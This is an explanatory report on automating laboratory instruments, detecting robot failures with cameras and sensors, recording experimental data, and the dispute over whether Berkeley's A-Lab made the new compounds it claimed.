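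MHS does not work with devices that have no programmable interface, so it leaves the hardest cases to manufacturers. Some are cooperating. Tecan is adding MHS support to its liquid-handling robots, and QIAGEN has a working trial on a machine that purifies DNA and RNA. Danaher has said only that it is exploring the possibilities with Anthropic. Their interest suggests that manufacturers will open some of their equipment to agents if customers want this, although supporting MHS does not commit them to offering open file formats or free APIs.

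| Remedy | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| SiLA 2 or OPC UA LADS | A driver for each device | Whether a valid command makes sense; loading samples |
| Screen-operating agent | An expert's demonstration of each procedure | Unknown reliability; changes to the manufacturer's software |
| Model Hardware Standard | A programmable interface and a description of the device | Devices with no interface; physical faults the agent misreads |

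Another option is to build robots that use instruments as people do. The chief executive of Medra, a robotics company that does this, told R&D World that its robots can operate more than 75 percent of existing instruments. If the company's own estimate is roughly right, many laboratories could automate equipment they already own without waiting for manufacturers to redesign it.

### MIT's robot-built laser

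Optics experiments are unusually hard for a robot because researchers build much of the instrument themselves, from separate lenses, mirrors and cameras on a table. The work can take months, according to *Robotic lab sets up and runs optics experiments on demand* (Chu, 2026). Moving a part by less than a tenth of a millimetre can stop the experiment from working.

*A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery* (Choi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robotic arm built a laser cavity, a pair of facing mirrors with a crystal between them. A second laser, the pump, energises the crystal, which amplifies light as it bounces between the mirrors.

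People supplied the layout and mounted each part in a 3D-printed housing with a magnetic base and a printed marker that cameras could recognise. They also made a motorised tool to turn the small knobs that tilt the mirrors. A person then scattered ten parts over the table, and the robot found, placed and aligned them to produce a working laser without further help.

The arm is accurate to about 0.1 millimetres, which is not good enough for the most sensitive parts, so the robot corrects its work by measuring the beam. Suppose the beam lands a distance y from its target on a camera. The robot moves the part by a small amount Δx and sees the beam shift by Δy. If the beam keeps responding in the same way, the next move should be:

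−Δx(y + Δy)/Δy

For example, if the beam is 2 millimetres off target and moving a lens by 0.5 millimetres reduces the error to 1.5 millimetres, then Δy is −0.5 and the formula gives a further move of 1.5 millimetres in the same direction. The robot then measures again and repeats the correction if necessary.

The software looks for two spots of light, one from the pump beam and another from light reflected between the mirrors. It then uses Bayesian optimisation to turn the knobs that tilt the mirror until the spots overlap. This worked from all ten starting positions in the test and took five or six attempts each time.

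The robot could also repair the laser. After someone moved a lens by about a centimetre, it restored the beam in all ten trials, in just under three minutes on average. After the researchers turned all the mirror knobs at random, it succeeded in nine of ten trials. Choi and colleagues filmed two successful builds, but they do not report how many complete builds failed.

Much of this success came from redesigning the parts for the robot, the second demand in the Renaissance Philanthropy call. The housings let the robot grip every lens and mirror the same way, whatever its shape. The 2026 system also followed a layout its user provided, whereas the group's earlier platform, in *AI-Driven Robotics for Free-Space Optics* (2025), included generative AI.

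The group has since made the table available to remote users through software called PICO. *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (Vaidya, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of what users can adjust on each part and what they can measure with it. The software checks every request against the catalogue and rejects any movement that would cause a collision, naming the part in the way. Its saved layout relies on each part having gone where the software sent it, within a tolerance that the researchers checked by experiment. If someone bumped a lens, the layout would be wrong until a camera measured the lens again.

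### Toronto's self-building laboratory

DeepTech's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a University of Toronto project called Self-Building Labs. The project builds the software and robot movements that connect commercial machines a laboratory already owns.

Researchers provide photographs of the laboratory, the model names of the equipment and any control interfaces they already have. An agent then builds a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory. It searches for a 3D model of each machine, or makes an approximate one from the manufacturer's pictures and specifications, and adds moving parts such as doors and lids. A camera on the robotic arm photographs the real laboratory from several positions so the agent can correct the twin.

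Another agent turns a scientific goal into experimental steps, and the agent that built the twin converts them into commands for the available machines. If the laboratory lacks a necessary skill, such as moving a plate into a particular instrument, the agent tries to develop it in simulation. A third agent looks for accidents such as collisions and spills in the simulation and writes safety rules to prevent them.

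The team tested the system by making cadmium sulphide quantum dots. The agents wrote a 236-command program for a liquid-handling robot, which varied the proportions of the ingredients and the starting acidity. A robotic arm then carried the 96-well plate to a sealer and then to a plate reader.

Loading the plate reader showed how awkward equipment made for people can be for a robot arm. The arm could not insert the plate with the grip it had used to carry it, so it had to set the plate on a stand, grip it again by a short side and slide it in. The agents divided the whole transfer into 19 stages without being told to. The simulation was not accurate enough for the tightest movements, so the arm also relied on cameras and force sensors to correct its position.

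The system completed the sequence from mixing to optical measurement. The aim was to show that it could run the procedure, not to find a better quantum dot. Its work with several robots and workstations was still in simulation.

In late October the team added a trial on an existing platform that carries out light-driven reactions in flowing liquid. The agents set up the procedure under expert supervision, and the platform ran ten experiments while a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument analysed its output. The team also tested a model that predicts when liquid and gas reach a given point in the tubing, since a reading taken too early would measure the previous sample. In a separate demonstration, the robot opened a drawer on a liquid chromatography instrument and loaded a plate. According to DeepTech, these additions still need human supervision and checks in the real laboratory.

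## What does an automated laboratory fail to notice and record?

An agent that can operate every instrument in a laboratory receives only what the sensors detect and the software saves. A chemist at the bench would notice that a solution had turned brown or that a pipette tip was still half full, but automated laboratories often have no sensor for such events. They also lose information that their instruments produce, such as the settings an operator tried and rejected, because the software never saves it.

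*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) distinguishes explicit failures, in which a device reports an error or stops responding, from implicit failures, in which it keeps running but produces invalid results. Explicit failures soon delay the experiments queued behind them, while implicit failures, such as contamination or a lapsed calibration, can spoil many experiments before anyone notices.

### What a person notices at the bench

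| What a person notices | What it may mean | How a laboratory can sense it |
|---|---|---|
| A solution has changed colour | Decay, contamination or the wrong reagent | Colour camera or absorbance reading |
| Particles have clumped | An uneven sample, or a tip about to clog | Camera or microscope image |
| A tip is clogged or holds a bubble | Too little liquid in the well | Pressure sensor in the pipette, camera, or a balance under the plate |
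| The air is humid | Powders and solvents are taking up water | Humidity sensor beside the sample |
| A bottle has been open for weeks | Evaporation or decay | Barcode with the batch and opening date, or a control sample made from that bottle |

Several of these problems can affect the same experiment. Shizume, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws in machine learning on non-ideal experimental data enable inverse design*, used a robot to make 11,520 small spots of paint that cool a surface by giving off heat. The solvent evaporates and absorbs water from the air, so the liquid in a bottle changes over time. Particles clumped in some spots, and some films did not fully cover the surface. The robot controlled nine settings: the volumes of seven liquids and the size and speed of each drop. These did not include humidity or the age of the solvent, so two spots with identical settings could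 still differ.

Humidity sensors are cheap, but it is harder to know in advance what is worth recording. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, point out that humidity and batch numbers may not be required fields in a database until an observant researcher finds that they matter. Those fields will be blank for earlier results, and computation cannot recover a value that left no trace in the other data.

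Some of what experts notice is also hard to put into words. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's argument that such tacit knowledge cannot be fully written down. An experienced researcher may recognise that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to explain how, so nobody can choose a sensor to detect that warning sign.

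### When a pipette delivers too little

Expensive pipetting robots can detect many dispensing faults. Hamilton's machines record the pressure in each pipette as it draws up and releases liquid, then compare the readings with those expected for that type of liquid. Robots with this monitoring cost $100,000 to $300,000, according to *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026). The cheaper Opentrons OT-2, which is common in university laboratories, has no pressure sensor and reports only software errors.

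AEGIS adds a webcam to the OT-2. For each well, the webcam takes four pictures of the tip, as it draws up liquid, carries it, dispenses it and moves away. A statistical model, fitted to 26 normal transfers, scores how unusual the pictures are. If the score is outside the normal range, a vision-language model examines the pictures and decides whether to pause the robot.

Setty and colleagues planted each fault five times with each liquid on a real robot. AEGIS caught all five missing tips. It caught three of five partial deliveries with each dye, red and yellow, but none with water. Sending every well to the vision-language model raised detection of partial deliveries to five of five for each dye, but only one of five for water. This approach also caught slightly fewer cases in which the tip had never drawn up liquid, because an empty tip looks normal after dispensing. With only five trials,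 three detections are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 23 to 88 percent.

The result for water is the most worrying, since many laboratory reagents are clear. A better camera would help only partly, because clear liquid in a clear tip has almost no contrast from the side. Setty and colleagues suggest photographing the plate from above after the run. Air bubbles were also hard to detect. In a separate test on recorded pictures, the statistical model alone caught 23 of 36 faults but only one of six bubbles, and it wrongly flagged six of ten normal transfers.

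AEGIS also checks the robot's program before a run. Two of 11 supposedly correct programs from Opentrons' own tutorials and library reused a tip when they should have taken a fresh one. The OT-2 could have run both without reporting an error.

### How LIRA checks a robot's work

*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera system for a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool. The robot carries racks of vials and plates of powder between instruments. LIRA checks whether each rack or plate sits properly in its holder and whether the door of the X-ray diffractometer is open or closed. Fixed webcams check the placement of racks in an LC-MS machine and a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument. A crooked plate can ruin a measurement, and a misplaced rack can make the sampling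 needle miss the vial or break.

A typical check has four steps:

1. The robot puts down a rack and moves its camera to a fixed position above it.
2. It sends a photograph to a small vision-language model with a set question, such as whether the white rack is on its holder properly.
3. The model answers true or false. If the answer is false, it adds which way the rack is off and whether the robot can correct it.
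4. If the rack has shifted in a straight line, the robot gives it a small push and takes another photograph. If the rack has turned, the robot pauses and asks for a person.

LIRA's model learned to tell good rack placements from bad ones by training on 540 labelled photographs, for which the researchers had deliberately shifted or turned the racks. It does not measure how far a rack is from its correct position. The training raised the share of test photographs it got completely right from 42.9 percent to 97.9 percent. A conventional image classifier trained on the same set got 86.3 percent right.

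The researchers then moved racks and plates by hand in 200 tests on the real equipment. LIRA was right in 97.5 percent of them, making three errors with the magnetic resonance rack and two with the diffractometer plate. Zhou and colleagues blame a cluttered background for those three but do not explain the other two. They also mention errors with the LC-MS rack, which is almost the same colour as its holder, but none of the five errors involved that rack.

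No placement went wrong by itself while the robot ran the full procedure, so all of this evidence comes from staged errors. In a separate eight-hour trial, the robot completed 600 pickups and placements without a failure. When real errors are this rare, false alarms can matter more than misses. If one placement in 1,000 goes wrong and the software rejects 2 percent of the good ones, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every real error, and each false alarm would cause an unnecessary push or a call for help. An overall accuracy of 97.5 percent does not show how often false alarms would occur.

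Even with 11 inspections, the robot's arm took 873 seconds per run, down from 1,367, mainly because it now finds its position from printed markers instead of by touch.

LIRA checks where containers are but not what is in them. A rack would pass inspection even if a vial were empty or its powder badly clumped. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the system to check vial placement and cap removal. Other groups have used cameras to detect crystals, bubbles and changes in liquid level.

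General-purpose models seem to need this kind of special training. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a chemistry laboratory and added faults such as slipping glassware and skipped steps. In 52 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a failure had occurred, compared with 91 percent for a model trained on the simulated failures. GPT-5.4 found the moment of failure 16 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the trained model. The trained model was tested in simulated settings like those in its training data, so it could do worse in a real laboratory. *From Sensing to Reasoning* tested other models on laboratory tasks, including checking photographs to see if equipment was ready, and none had an overall accuracy above 80 percent.

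### Who gets the alert at night

A-Lab in Berkeley runs overnight without staff. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting powder runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always reset themselves. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that a graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

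The laboratory loses a few hours to these explicit failures. If a robot spilled only half a sample, the student might get no alert.

An alert also depends on the system that sends it. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes Pupavision, a camera and AI agent that monitor fruit flies as they develop. While Pupavision was still in development, someone working on its display stopped a video service without realising that the camera's recording depended on it. Nobody noticed for 51 hours. The flies kept developing during that time, so later photographs could not replace the missing ones.

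The developers then separated the recording from the agent and added a heartbeat, a message the device sends at regular intervals to confirm that it is working. If the message does not arrive, the researcher knows that something has failed. This works even if the whole device loses power, when it could not send an error message. In a later 26-day run, the camera kept recording during the 11 days when the agent was logged out.

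### What instruments throw away

When an expert uses a microscope, the software handles a long series of commands and images but typically saves only the final result. A published methods section then reduces hours of work to a short summary. Pinkard and Norlin argue that this discards the evidence an AI system would need to learn how experts recognise problems, adjust settings and change their approach.

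For example, an operator focusing a microscope gives the command to capture an image and gets a blurred one. The operator moves the focus by 5 micrometres, the instrument confirms the move, and the next image is sharp. If the software saves only the sharp image, a model can learn what a sharp image looks like but not how to correct the focus when an image is blurred.

Pinkard and Norlin propose saving the whole sequence and using it to train a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use to predict the next piece of text. The model would learn to predict the operator's next command from the images, commands and instrument responses so far. Given a blurred image, for example, it would predict how far to move the focus. A blurred image often looks much the same whether the lens is too high or too low, so the operator may first move it the wrong way. A full log would include that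 mistake and its correction, which is useful because the model also needs to learn how to recover from mistakes.

This approach could capture some tacit knowledge, since operators would not have to explain what they were doing. But a log contains only what passes through the software. If an operator adjusted the microscope because the table was shaking, the log would include the adjustment but not the reason.

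Pinkard and Norlin use focusing as an example and did not train a model. Focusing may not need such logs, because *EAA* (2026) describes agents that already focus a microscope using existing vision-language models and software tools. The case for keeping logs is stronger for troubleshooting that depends on experience with a particular instrument or sample.

Pinkard and Norlin acknowledge several obstacles:

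- **Data volume.** Experiments can produce far more data than anyone can practically keep. A four-megapixel camera that saves ten 16-bit images a second would fill about 2.3 terabytes in eight hours. The commands take up very little space, so a laboratory could keep all of them and only some of the images. It would then have to decide which images matter before knowing what a model could learn from them.
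- **Incentives.** The logs would be most useful if many laboratories pooled them, but each laboratory would have to spend time preparing data that mainly helps others. Maffettone and colleagues add that researchers fear losing their lead to competitors. They suggest making uploads easier, giving credit when others use the data, and having funders and journals require sharing.
- **Manual steps.** Much work in biology still happens outside any software. Digital pipettes and electronic notebooks can record some of it, but a person may also shake a tube or warm a slide without recording it anywhere.
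- **Reliability.** A model trained this way could still make things up. Pinkard and Norlin would start it on simple tasks, check its results against known physical limits, and give it more freedom only as it proves reliable.

### What a usable record contains

A usable record contains the result, the metadata needed to interpret it, and the provenance of the sample and data (where they came from and what happened to them). Maffettone and colleagues recommend recording this information as close to its source as possible, because people who fill it in later leave things out. They also recommend numbering each version of the list of required fields, so that anyone using old data can tell whether humidity is missing because a sensor failed or because nobody was recording it yet.

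The two invented entries below are for the same chemical reaction. In the first, the robot delivered only half the catalyst.

| Field | Failed experiment | Successful experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Catalyst B, 80 °C, 2 hours | Catalyst B, 80 °C, 2 hours |
| Reason for running it | Highest predicted yield | Repeat of the failed experiment |
| Catalyst requested | 50 microlitres | 50 microlitres |
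| Catalyst delivered | About 25 microlitres, from the pressure trace | 50 microlitres, from the pressure trace |
| Reagent batch | C7, opened 41 days earlier | C7, opened 41 days earlier |
| Room | 23 °C, 61% humidity | 23 °C, 60% humidity |
| Measurement | LC-MS, method 4, raw file saved | LC-MS, method 4, raw file saved |
| Control sample | Normal | Normal |
| Measured yield | 9% | 62% |
| Status | Not valid for this recipe | Valid |
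| Probable cause | Clogged tip; photograph saved | None needed |
| Next action | Replace the tip and repeat | Send the result to the optimiser |

An optimiser given only the recipe and yield would receive results of 9 and 62 percent for the same reaction. It might average them to about 36 percent and switch to a worse catalyst. The amount delivered explains the difference. If the robot had delivered all 50 microlitres and the yield had still been 9 percent, the experiment would have been a valid test of a poor recipe, and its result should have gone to the optimiser.

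AEGIS already produces part of the entry for a failure. When it pauses the robot, it reports the well, the type of fault, the vision-language model's reasoning and where it saved the photographs. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, go further by linking each result to the hypothesis, the settings, earlier failed attempts and the reasons for each decision. They have tried this on computational research, which is much easier to log than physical laboratory work because software can record every step.

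### How missing failures bias a model

Suppose chemists try 100 reactions. Thirty work, with an average yield of 70 percent, and the other 70 reactions average 5 percent. The average yield across all 100 is 24.5 percent. If the chemists publish all 30 successes but only five of the failures, the published average is about 61 percent. A model trained on the published reactions will predict that most reactions work, and it will have few failed reactions to learn from.

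Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026), in *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, call this reporting bias. They distinguish it from selection bias, which arises because chemists prefer familiar reagents and conditions. Publishing every failure would correct only the reporting bias.

Bisht and colleagues describe an experiment in which Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues measured the effect of both. When they changed a balanced set of training data to match the published mix of successes and failures, the correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49. The drop was larger for smaller training sets. In one type of published reaction, almost 45,000 of 75,600 examples used the same reagent, and copying that imbalance raised the prediction error by about 30 percent.

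Failed experiments can help train a model when successes are scarce. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato and colleagues (2025) started with a model that was correct on 52.9 percent of test reactions. According to Bisht and colleagues, ordinary training on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9 percent. Training that also used 748 negative examples raised it to 58.6 percent. With 220 successes, however, ordinary training on the successes alone worked better. The negative examples were computer-generated, so this is only indirect evidence for the value of real failures. Raccuglia and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a model with one laboratory's unpublished failures and found that it chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did.

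Boser and colleagues try to reconstruct the missing failures. Their software hides some known successes, called spies, among reactions with unknown results, and trains a model to distinguish the remaining known successes from this mixed group. The spies' scores indicate roughly how other successes in the group would score, so the software treats reactions that score below nearly all the spies as probable failures.

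They tested this on 3,955 reactions by hiding known results. Of the reactions the software labelled as failures, 91 percent had yields of 20 percent or less, and it found about two-thirds of the hidden failures. The method assumes that the known successes are typical of all successes. That was true in the test, where the known successes were chosen at random, but selection bias makes it doubtful for published reactions.

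Automated laboratories could avoid much of this problem by saving every result. Shizume and colleagues kept their badly formed paint spots in the training data, and their models' errors still fell steadily as the number of samples grew from 10 to 10,000. The flawed samples did not prevent learning, but the experiment does not show whether they helped, because the team did not train a comparison model without them.

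Robots also add false failures. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* notes that robot-run experiments include many more low yields than patents do, partly because the robots test combinations more systematically and partly because tiny dispensing errors can spoil a reaction. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* adds that reaction datasets leave out failures, as well as how chemists purified the reagents, mixed them and changed the temperature. Models trained on such data can make wrong predictions with high confidence, and the usual ways of estimating their uncertainty do not reveal these errors.

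Language models learn from the same published literature, so they may also overestimate how often experiments succeed. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing this by giving several models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, asking for each trial's chance of success, and comparing the answers with the actual results.

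## How does software turn a raw signal into a finding, and how often is it wrong?

A diffractometer measures X-ray intensity at a series of angles. Software then turns those measurements into a claim such as "this powder is mostly magnesium nickel oxide", and that claim can be wrong even when the robots and the instrument have worked correctly.

The best-documented example is A-Lab in Berkeley. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Outside chemists examined the same X-ray patterns and concluded that it had made no new compounds. In January 2026, *Nature* published a correction that confirmed 36 of the compounds but withdrew the claim that they were new to science.

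### From an X-ray pattern to a percentage

A crystal repeats the same small block of atoms, called the unit cell, in every direction. The angle of each X-ray peak depends on the distance between layers of atoms:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Diffractometers usually report 2θ. With a common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), layers 4.2 ångströms apart give a peak at a 2θ of about 21 degrees, and layers 2.1 ångströms apart one at about 43 degrees. The positions of the peaks show the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. If a powder contains several compounds, their patterns overlap.

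A-Lab's diffractometer scanned each powder from 10 to 100 degrees in eight minutes. The software then needed a list of compounds the powder might contain, and it took most of them from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (about 200,000 entries) by looking for structures that shared elements with the target. It had no measured pattern for the target itself, so it calculated one from a predicted structure. Such predictions overestimate a crystal's volume by about 4 percent, which puts the calculated peaks at the wrong angles. According to the supplement to the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, a machine-learning correction cut the average volume error to 1.8 percent. An error of that size still shifts a peak at 43 degrees by about a quarter of a degree.

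Next, a neural network predicted which compounds were present. It had been trained on 200 simulated patterns for each candidate, with distortions such as strained crystals and impurity peaks. To estimate confidence, the software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of certain connections switched off. If 90 of the 100 runs gave the same compound, the confidence was 90 percent. But because every run used the same list of candidates, all 100 could return the same wrong compound if the right one wasn't on the list.

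The last step was Rietveld refinement, the standard way to test a proposed mixture against a whole pattern. The software calculates the pattern that the mixture should produce and adjusts details such as the size of each unit cell and the amount of each compound until the two patterns match as closely as possible. A common score for the remaining mismatch is:

Rwp = √[Σ w(y − c)² / Σ wy²]

At each angle, y is the measured intensity, c is the calculated intensity, and w is a weight that is larger for more precise readings. A perfect match gives a score of zero.

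Refinement normally takes an expert's judgement, because adjusting the parameters in the wrong order can lead to a meaningless fit. A-Lab used a program that had learned the order by trial and error, rewarded for lowering Rwp. The program's developers trained it on eight patterns of a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other powders, where it recovered the known proportions reasonably well. A-Lab then applied it to targets that together contained 33 elements. When the automated fit was poor, people analysed the pattern by hand.

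Refinement gives the percentage of each compound by weight. If the target made up more than half of the powder, A-Lab moved on. Otherwise, it tried another recipe. A false success would therefore end the search too early. Misidentified by-products could also lead A-Lab to reject recipes that would have worked, because it used a table of the reactions it had seen to skip recipes that seemed bound to fail.

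### Two crystals with almost the same pattern

Chemists call a row of metal atoms ordered when two elements, A and B, strictly alternate, and disordered when equal numbers of A and B appear in random order.

Both rows have the same spacing between neighbouring atoms, so both produce the same main peak, where the waves from neighbours arrive in step and add up. The ordered row also repeats at twice that spacing, which allows an extra peak at a smaller angle. The waves from neighbouring atoms arrive exactly out of step there, so they cancel except for the difference between A and B. In the disordered row, every position holds the same mixture on average, so the waves at that angle cancel.

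X-rays scatter from electrons, so an atom's contribution is roughly proportional to its number of electrons. The height of a peak depends on the square of the combined wave. If a and b are the numbers of electrons in the two atoms, the extra peak is smaller than the main one by a factor of:

((a − b) / (a + b))²

| Elements | Electrons | Height of the extra peak, relative to the main one |
|---|---|---|
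| Magnesium and nickel | 12 and 28 | 16% |
| Zirconium and tin | 40 and 50 | 1.2% |
| Chromium and iron | 24 and 26 | 0.16% |
| Tin and antimony | 50 and 51 | 0.01% |

Real crystals have different figures because they contain other atoms, such as oxygen, and their layers run in many directions. But the pattern of a magnesium-nickel compound can still show whether the metals are ordered, while the pattern of a tin-antimony compound almost certainly can't, so software couldn't recover that information from an ordinary scan.

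All four pairs occur in A-Lab's targets, which came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures. The calculations require a whole atom at every position, so the database contains only ordered structures. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear in it as an ordered compound that nobody has made.

### The critique

Before choosing targets, Szymanski and colleagues removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a dataset that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. They acknowledged the check was not exhaustive but believed that 52 of the 58 targets had not been reported before.

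Within six weeks, chemists at Princeton and University College London posted a preprint disputing the results. The published version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined 43 compounds: the original 41 and two that people had finished by regrinding or reheating the powder. The chemists had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, an approach they call far from ideal, and they do not claim their own fits are definitive.

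A-Lab's team had classed seven of the 43 as partial successes, with less than half of the powder being the target. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the other 36. (These are not the same 36 compounds that the correction later confirmed.)

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
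| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correct but already in the database | 3 |

The Mg₃NiO₄ result shows two of these errors. The predicted structure, with magnesium and nickel in fixed positions, should give a peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none. A-Lab's team fitted the pattern using a structure file in which the two metals were mixed at random. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the size of the unit cell is exactly what chemists would expect for three parts magnesium to one part nickel. So the powder had the right composition but was a familiar kind of mixture rather than the predicted crystal.

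The predicted pattern for a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen is almost identical to that of a disordered compound reported in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern as a mixture of that known compound and some tin oxide.

A-Lab made a more basic error with Ba₂ZrSnO₆. Its fit left several clear peaks unexplained, while Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting powders and two known compounds. For a compound of magnesium, vanadium, copper and oxygen, the scan started at 10 degrees and so missed the peak at 9.3 degrees that would prove the ordering.

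Leeman and colleagues accept that A-Lab probably made three of the compounds as predicted, a success rate of 3 in 58, or 5 percent. They conclude that none of the three was new, because other researchers had reported them all by the time the A-Lab paper appeared.

They object more broadly to relying on a score such as Rwp. A missing peak and a slightly wrong peak shape can raise the score by the same amount, even though the missing peak may disprove the whole claim and the wrong shape may not matter. A program rewarded only for lowering the score cannot tell which peaks matter. They also argue that a new compound has to fit the data better than the known compounds that the same ingredients could form.

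### The replies and the correction

In a response that Leeman and colleagues quote, A-Lab's team conceded that its analysis fell short of human standards, but said the system offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". The team also argued that "new" had meant new to A-Lab. The original paper did describe the targets as new to the laboratory, but it also called them novel in its title and said that most had never been made.

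The team had a better defence on disorder, because it had already stated in the original methods section that a disordered version of the target counted as a success if it had the same crystal structure and overall composition. Leeman and colleagues reject that rule because ordering can change how a material conducts electricity, responds to a magnetic field or speeds up a reaction. A disordered powder might therefore lack the predicted properties.

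In January 2026, more than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a manual re-analysis in *Author Correction*. For each pattern, they checked whether any known compound could explain the peaks as well as the target did. In 36 of 40 cases, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. The other four were inconclusive because the target's pattern was too similar to those of known compounds. They excluded one more compound, the one with chromium and iron, because it had been in the software's training data by mistake.

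The official result is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63 percent, and the title has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". According to the correction, "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. Reviewers assessed the re-analysis after publication.

The re-analysis used the original X-ray data, so it could correct bad fits but could not show how atoms are ordered when X-rays barely distinguish them. It also does not show that the powders were pure. Szymanski and colleagues say many contain prominent by-products, probably because the reactions had not finished after four hours in the furnace.

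The corrected supplement also lists earlier work on each target, which weakens the original claim more than the change from 41 to 36 does. It cites reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 targets. A-Lab's team counted 38 of those 44 as made, but only 4 of the 13 with no listed report. These counts include the four inconclusive compounds and the two that people finished by hand. The unreported compounds may be harder to make, which would explain why nobody had reported them. Either way, the high success rate came mostly from compounds close to ones that chemists had already made.

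Both analyses support A-Lab's synthesis of one compound, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The lab's first recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 degrees Celsius. At 800 degrees, they formed two stable by-products that had little tendency to react further. Another recipe gave peaks that matched no known compound. The software treated this as a different route and continued with it at higher temperatures, and at 1,000 degrees the target made up 75 percent of the powder. Leeman and colleagues find this result convincing but count the compound as already known. Szymanski and colleagues note that it was reported, as a natural mineral, after they had submitted their paper, so the robots apparently made it before anyone had published it.

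### How often was the analysis wrong?

| Judgement | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | The analysis finds the target, ordered or disordered | 41 of 58 (71%) |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | The evidence supports the predicted structure | 3 of 58 (5%) |
| Leeman and colleagues, stricter test | The compound is also new to science | 0 of 58 |
| Correction, 2026 | The pattern can't be explained without the target, ordered or disordered | 36 of 57 (63%) |

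By the correction's standard, the analysis was unproven in 4 of 40 reported successes, or 10 percent. Leeman and colleagues think the data fit the opposite conclusion in at least 40 of 43 cases. Much of this gap comes from how success is defined. A-Lab often succeeded if success means getting the right elements into the right kind of crystal. But the critics are right that the paper did not show that the lab made the exact structure in the database, or anything new.

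The definition explains only part of the gap. For compounds such as Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the two groups disagree about whether the powder contained much of the target in any form. The re-analysis used the original data and was reviewed, so it is better evidence than fits to digitised graphs, but the people who made the original claim carried it out. An independent group could settle the matter by measuring the powders with another method.

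People had already stepped in where the automated fits were poor, so neither error rate describes the software alone. The 10 percent figure also covers only reported successes, so it excludes any targets that were present but that A-Lab missed. After such a miss, A-Lab would have kept trying unnecessary recipes.

### Better ways to check a pattern

Software could report several explanations with a probability for each, where A-Lab's software gave the loop a single answer. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two explanations:

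odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the pattern under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a chemist thinks, before any scan, that a pair of metals is nine times as likely to be disordered as ordered, which gives the ordered compound a 10 percent probability. For tin and antimony, both arrangements would produce the same pattern, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent. For magnesium and nickel, a missing ordering peak might be 50 times as likely if the metals are disordered. The odds against the ordered compound would then be 450 to 1 (9 × 50), and its probability would fall to about 0.2 percent.

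With tin and antimony, the software could then request a different measurement instead of recording a success. It can't base that decision on the neural network's 90 percent confidence, which is the share of runs that agreed. That figure doesn't account for how plausible each compound was beforehand or for compounds missing from the list.

A different instrument helps only if it responds to the feature in dispute. A-Lab's team examined one failed sample by energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, an element analysis available on many electron microscopes. They measured 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the 0.66 expected from the recipe, so some of the phosphorus had evaporated in the furnace. The same test would not distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one, because both contain the same elements in the same amounts. It can also mislead if the powder is a mixture, since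 the result may be an average over several compounds.

Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, so they can often distinguish elements that look alike to X-rays. Leeman and colleagues cite a neutron study that found partial ordering of nickel with zinc and with cobalt in phosphates. But neutron experiments need a reactor or an accelerator, so a laboratory could use them only for its most important samples. Single-crystal X-ray diffraction is also more reliable than powder diffraction, if someone can grow the crystal. The furnace system that A-Lab is installing should reveal more about intermediate compounds, but if it relies on X-rays, it will have the same difficulty detecting ordering.

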